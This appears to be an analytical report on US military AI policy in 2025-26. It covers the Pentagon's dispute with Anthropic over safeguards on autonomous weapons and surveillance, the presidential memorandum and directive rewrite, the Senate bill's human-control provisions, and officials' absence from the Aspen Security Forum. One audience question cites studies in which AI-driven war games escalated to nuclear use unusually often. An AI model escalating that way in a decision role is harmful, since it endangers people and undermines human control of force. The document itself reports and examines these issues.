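In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove contract safeguards against using its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States. In February and March the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company, and the two sides went to court.

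Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human oversight, and that the law on surveillance had not caught up with what AI can do. The administration's argument is about who should decide. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, bases public trust in the military on an unbroken chain of command and accountability. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable or block an AI system that troops depend on.

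Anthropic was asking for more than the Pentagon's policy requires, because Directive 3000.09 allows fully autonomous weapons that pass review. But Hegseth can rewrite a directive without asking Congress, so a promise to follow existing policy would have protected Anthropic less than a clause in its contract. The administration also has a practical point, because a commander who uses software from several vendors cannot easily plan around a different list of forbidden uses for each.

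Under the memorandum, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though exceptions of up to a year are allowed. Nguyen and Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, report that many people saw this as a response to Anthropic. That month, they still described the dispute as a legal battle.

### Rewriting the directive

Under Secretary Emil Michael thinks that policy on autonomy should change more often. His view has some support in the record. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, writes in *Noteworthy* that the 2023 version was the first major update since 2012. In line with Michael's view, the June memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year after that.

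In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected that a rapid rewrite could endanger American and allied troops. He asked what protection they would have if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, wanted a narrower update to the definitions, since people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. These positions are partly compatible with Michael's, because officials can revise definitions every year without weakening the tests a weapon has to pass.

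The deadline was September 3, and it is unclear whether Hegseth met it. The Pentagon wants an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would use such weapons, to begin operating by October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

The status of the 2020 principles is also uncertain. Hegseth's January order implied that the department would reassess earlier restraints, and the June memorandum requires agencies to bring all their relevant policies into line with it. The memorandum does not mention the five principles, but its requirement for "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" AI overlaps with two of them, "reliable" and "governable". The memorandum has no direct equivalent of "equitable", but it forbids agencies from using AI to "embed ideological bias".

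Some commanders have urged caution about giving weapons more freedom. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), by a former Army Ranger platoon leader, makes a detailed case for caution. In Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos gave permission to fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. The platoon hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI might have caught the contradiction and would want its advice, but would not let it make the decision in close ground combat, where a child by the road might be playing or planting a bomb. Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at sea or at high altitude.

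The story can support either side, because it is about a human who had good information and still got it wrong. However, Ramos could tell the commander at once whose decision it had been. That is a strong reason to keep a person responsible, but it doesn't settle whether the person or the software would make fewer mistakes.

### Congress and the Slotkin bill

Several Democrats, including Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, introduced bills on military AI in 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense policy bill on June 10, mostly using a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons rather than Slotkin's. It also took substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Republicans on the committee accepted the text.

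The draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing review process into law, so that a defense secretary could no longer drop them on their own authority. It would also make the phrase more concrete by requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. The military would log failures and near misses. A ban on AI deciding to launch nuclear weapons would write into law the one limit that everyone on the 2023 panel supported.

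The committee still wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the draft does not require a person to approve each attack. The draft is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals, including Slotkin's. It also relies on an office for realistic testing whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. The committee's vote did not make any of this binding, because both chambers of Congress have to agree on a final bill.

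## The 2025 withdrawal and the 2026 forum without serving officials

When the Senate committee voted in June 2026, no senior Pentagon official had answered questions in Aspen for almost two years. The Pentagon under Pete Hegseth withdrew its speakers from the July 2025 forum with a day's notice and had nobody on the 2026 program. Its leaders continued to speak publicly about AI elsewhere.

### A day's notice

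Defense News named nine officials whom the Pentagon withdrew on July 14, 2025. Four of them mattered most for autonomous systems. Navy Secretary John Phelan would have ended the Navy's absence from the July stage. Admiral Samuel Paparo commanded forces in the Pacific, where the Pentagon wanted Replicator's drones. General Bryan Fenton led Special Operations Command, which had bought the counter-drone system that Doug Beck cited as a success in 2024. Beck was due to appear for a third straight July, about six weeks before Replicator's deadline. The officials' planned subjects included AI and national security, and the use of commercial technology in war.

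Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the officials would stay away because the forum's values "do not align with the values of the DOD". Kingsley Wilson, the press secretary, told the website Just the News that the forum promoted "the evil of globalism" and that the department would not legitimize an organization that invited the "architects of chaos abroad and failure at home". Axios reported that Hegseth posted a screenshot of the site's headline with the comment "Correct".

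The three objected to the host and its guests, not to the subjects on the program. Wilson's description of the guests was only partly fair. The closing panel included Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's former national security adviser, but also Mark Esper, Donald Trump's former defense secretary.

The Aspen Security Forum (2025) replied in a statement that it had invited senior administration officials, several of cabinet rank, and that "our invitations remain open". The withdrawal applied only to the Defense Department. Adam Boehler, the administration's hostage envoy, stayed on the Aspen Security Forum's *2025 Agenda* (2025), though the forum's list of recordings has no session with him.

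### Speaking for DIU

The panel on commercial technology went ahead on July 16 with two company executives, a Stanford academic and nobody from DIU. The moderator, Jim Sciutto of CNN, told the audience that DIU's part was "one of the victims of the Defense Department's decision", according to the Aspen Security Forum's *From Acquisition to Adoption* (2025).

Sciutto asked the academic, Joe Felter, to judge DIU's progress in Beck's place. Felter thought it was doing well. He mostly repeated what Beck had said a year earlier about DIU's money and its staff in the commands, and added that it reported directly to the defense secretary. Felter said he could list examples of equipment that had reached troops but gave none, and he may not have had Beck's figures.

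Christian Brose of Anduril cited a DIU prototype contract that had put his company's counter-drone equipment into the Middle East five or six years earlier. Anduril's engineers kept rebuilding the equipment there as the threat changed, and the company went on to do larger work for the services. Brose said it had never been DIU's job to change the Pentagon, because the services have to change themselves. He guessed that about 2% of the defense budget would be enough, and asked to see "the programs that are really delivering on the scale that we need".

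Replicator was the Pentagon's main attempt to meet that demand, and nobody on the panel mentioned it. Beck could have said how many drones had arrived. T.S. Allen gave a rough figure five weeks later. Sciutto also asked whether that month's big spending law put money in the right places. Brose thought so, but said the department was still working out how to spend the money.

Near the end, Sciutto asked whether anyone was overseeing companies that build such powerful technology so quickly. "Oversight is alive and well," Brose replied. He said the military already had legal, policy and ethical rules for testing new technology and learning when to trust it, and that these were flexible enough for AI-enabled weapons. He worried that the Pentagon was moving weapons through the process too slowly. Brose is right that the rules exist, Directive 3000.09 among them, but a manufacturer is not a reliable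 source on how strictly officials apply them. Only the Pentagon could have answered the obvious follow-up question of whether officials had ever sent a weapon back after a review.

### Anthropic and OpenAI on military use

The next day's panel on AI and national security consisted of Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic, Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI and Charlie Dent, a former Republican congressman. The Pentagon had just announced contracts with both companies and other leading AI developers. In the Aspen Security Forum's *Cracking the Code* (2025), Mulligan gives much of the credit to the Chief Digital and AI Office, which had no representative on the program.

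The contracts were unusual because they did not specify a product. Chhabra said the companies would first contribute time and expertise to work out what AI could do for the department. Mulligan thought this was the right order, since "the government doesn't know what it needs AI to do for it" and the companies had a better idea. This approach partly addresses Brose's earlier complaint about requirements written years in advance. An official might have disputed Mulligan's claim, which came from a supplier, or explained how the department would keep vendors from identifying needs to suit their own products.

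Chhabra and Mulligan emphasized different points about combat. Chhabra said too few people had thought about how AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks) might work in warfighting, and he wanted the companies and the Pentagon to study this together. When Shashank Joshi of The Economist pressed him for examples, Chhabra suggested a team of agents operating in cyberspace, but admitted nobody yet knew how people would work with them.

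Mulligan advised against starting on the battlefield, because the stakes there were very high and the models needed more testing. She would have started with military health care, such as treating traumatic brain injury. She said OpenAI was not removing humans from critical decisions or enabling mass surveillance "right now", and that it would need to re-examine its policy lines as models became more capable.

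Both companies came to Aspen with views about where the military should use their models, but nobody there could say whether the Pentagon would let a vendor set limits. Hegseth answered that question six months later with his "any lawful use" order, which led to the dispute with Anthropic.

An audience question about nuclear war also needed an answer from someone who plans for it. Emma Belcher, president of Plowshares, a group that works to reduce nuclear threats, asked about studies in which war games that relied on AI escalated to nuclear use unusually often. Mulligan did not know the studies. She said a war game that OpenAI had just hosted in Aspen had not escalated that way, which is weak evidence, and then described OpenAI's work with the national laboratories on maintaining nuclear weapons without test explosions.

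### July 2026: the former officials return

The Aspen Security Forum's *2026 Agenda* (2026) lists no serving American officer and no civilian Pentagon leader. The closest is Robert Lighthizer, who chairs the Defense Policy Board, a Pentagon advisory body, but he was there to discuss trade. Other governments sent defense officials, including Belgium's defense minister and Norway's chief of defense.

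While attending the forum, McBrien, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) discussed the officials' absence in *Dispatches from the 2026 Aspen Security Forum*. Kori Schake of the American Enterprise Institute thought that officials did not want to hear how disappointing their policies were, and that part of the Republican Party resents gatherings where an elite builds consensus. The second explanation better fits Wilson's remark about globalism and the administration's similar treatment of a security conference in Halifax, Canada, which podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg mentioned. Alex Zerden, a former Treasury official, saw some benefit in the absence because it left more room for companies, foreign governments and civil society.

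Three of the nine officials withdrawn in 2025 returned to the forum in 2026, after leaving their posts. One was former Navy Secretary John Phelan, whom Hegseth had fired in April 2026, according to Axios' *Pete Hegseth fires U.S. Navy Secretary John Phelan* (2026). In the clip on Grabien's *Fmr. Navy Sec. John Phelan on Being Fired*, Phelan says he had focused on speed and on adopting technology in a "highly risk-averse" Pentagon, and that "maybe I pushed too hard".

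This resembles Beck's 2024 complaint about culture, but other people did not describe Phelan as a reformer removed by the bureaucracy. A person familiar with the situation told Axios that Phelan had not understood that his job was to follow orders. Bryan Clark, a naval analyst at the Hudson Institute, told The New York Times that Phelan was championing a battleship and a frigate while the department's leaders were turning to submarines, stealth aircraft, uncrewed systems and software. If Clark is right, Phelan was conservative about what to buy, even if he wanted to buy it quickly.

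The two accounts can both be true, and Phelan's interview doesn't seem to have settled the matter. The Aspen Security Forum's summary of the interview in *2026 ASF* (2026) covers shipbuilding, the industrial base and defense innovation. It features a quotation about how few companies build carriers, submarines and destroyers, and does not mention AI or autonomous weapons.

Fenton's former command now houses DAWG, but the panel he joined in Aspen was about the country's 250th anniversary and covered immigration, executive power and the role of the military.

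Vice Admiral Trey Whitworth, the former director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, had a subject much closer to AI in war, but he was the moderator. The speaker was the journalist Katrina Manson, who gave a half-hour lunchtime talk about her book on Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting program. The agenda marks the talk as "offstage", and it does not appear in the forum's list of 2026 recordings. That is a pity, because Whitworth could have compared Manson's account with his own experience.

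The two AI panels on the main stage covered other subjects. In one, the Dutch justice minister, an investor and representatives of Intel and the Hewlett Foundation discussed topics including code-breaking and AI-enabled cyberattacks. Intel and the foundation both help pay for the forum. In the other, Timothy Haugh, a former head of Cyber Command, and an executive of the Emirati company G42 talked about data centers, elections and computer chips. Uncrewed weapons came up in a session on Ukraine, according to the forum's Day 3 recap. Oleksiy Honcharuk, a former Ukrainian prime minister, said there that the specific technology mattered less than how quickly an army could change it at the front. An American official might have had to explain how to make such rapid changes under a two-year budget cycle.

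### Where officials speak now

Officials were avoiding the forum itself more than the people who attend it. Hegseth was willing to take questions elsewhere. The Reagan Foundation's *Keynote Discussion* (2025) records his interview with a Fox News journalist at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California in December 2025. The foundation's *Harnessing Innovation to Enable Lethality* (2025) is the transcript of a panel there with Phelan, who was still in office, the Air Force chief of staff, and Tara Murphy Dougherty of Govini, who had complained in Aspen about cost-plus contracts. *U.S. Navy Fighting Instructions with the Chief of Naval Operations* (2026) records the naval chief's appearance the following March at CSIS, a think tank. His host, Kari Bingen, was on an Aspen panel in July.

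Gordon Lubold, who had run the procurement panels in Aspen, moderated the Reagan forum's AI panel and questioned Paparo and Emil Michael alongside three business leaders. In the Reagan Foundation's *Deterrence by Design* (2025), Lubold asked Michael to explain the Pentagon's AI policy in terms that people could understand. Michael talked almost entirely about adoption. He said the department was "vastly" underusing AI and would soon spread it through office work, intelligence and warfighting, with warfighting including logistics, simulation and targeting. He described AI as a tool for extending what a person can take in, but did not say what it would be forbidden to do.

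Paparo came closer to the question of human control when asked how his command used AI. He said a commander should achieve the mission at the lowest cost in people, equipment, money and time, and so should not send a person to do a machine's job. But he added, "Don't lose human agency over the offensive operations." The more defensive the task, the more he would rely on machines.

This is the most specific remark about human control from a serving Pentagon leader in any of these conversations, and it resembles the exception for defensive systems in Directive 3000.09. It leaves open how much control "agency" requires. A commander who sends a hundred drones into a strait to hunt for warships has kept control of the operation, even if the drones choose the individual ships, but "agency" could also mean the much stricter requirement that a human approve every strike. Lubold did not ask which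 Paparo meant. He next asked whether the admiral was getting the equipment he needed, much the same subject as in Aspen.

In April 2026, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was asked at Vanderbilt University how autonomous weapons would fit into future wars. Nobody had asked his predecessor, CQ Brown, that question in Aspen. Caine said they would be a "key and essential part of everything we do". According to Defense One's *Autonomous weapons will be 'key part' of US warfare* (2026), he said the military was thinking hard about how to apply autonomy to drones and to command and control. He also wanted the government to write better contracts that share risk between buyer and seller.

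Caine, the military's top officer, made clear in his answer that he expects to use such weapons widely, but he said little about how. That was more noticeable because the Pentagon was in court with Anthropic, partly over fully autonomous weapons, and members of Congress were asking whether AI had played a part in a deadly strike on a school in Iran.

Officials have been much more forthcoming about getting staff to use AI. In July 2025 Mulligan complained in Aspen that AI was not available at every Pentagon workstation. Michael made a similar complaint that December, and the following April Caine said that the department's staff still lagged behind the public in using language models. Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that by September 2026 the department's generative AI platform, GenAI.mil, had passed 2 million users in a single week. Michael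 had put the department's size at 3 million people, so use has spread very quickly, although a count of users doesn't show how much of their work depends on the platform.

The Pentagon's top AI officer also rejected calls to slow AI development, saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". That is a reasonable objection to the United States stopping alone, but it does not address a slowdown that other countries would join. The difficulty there, which Esper raised in Aspen in 2023, is verifying that those countries are keeping their word.
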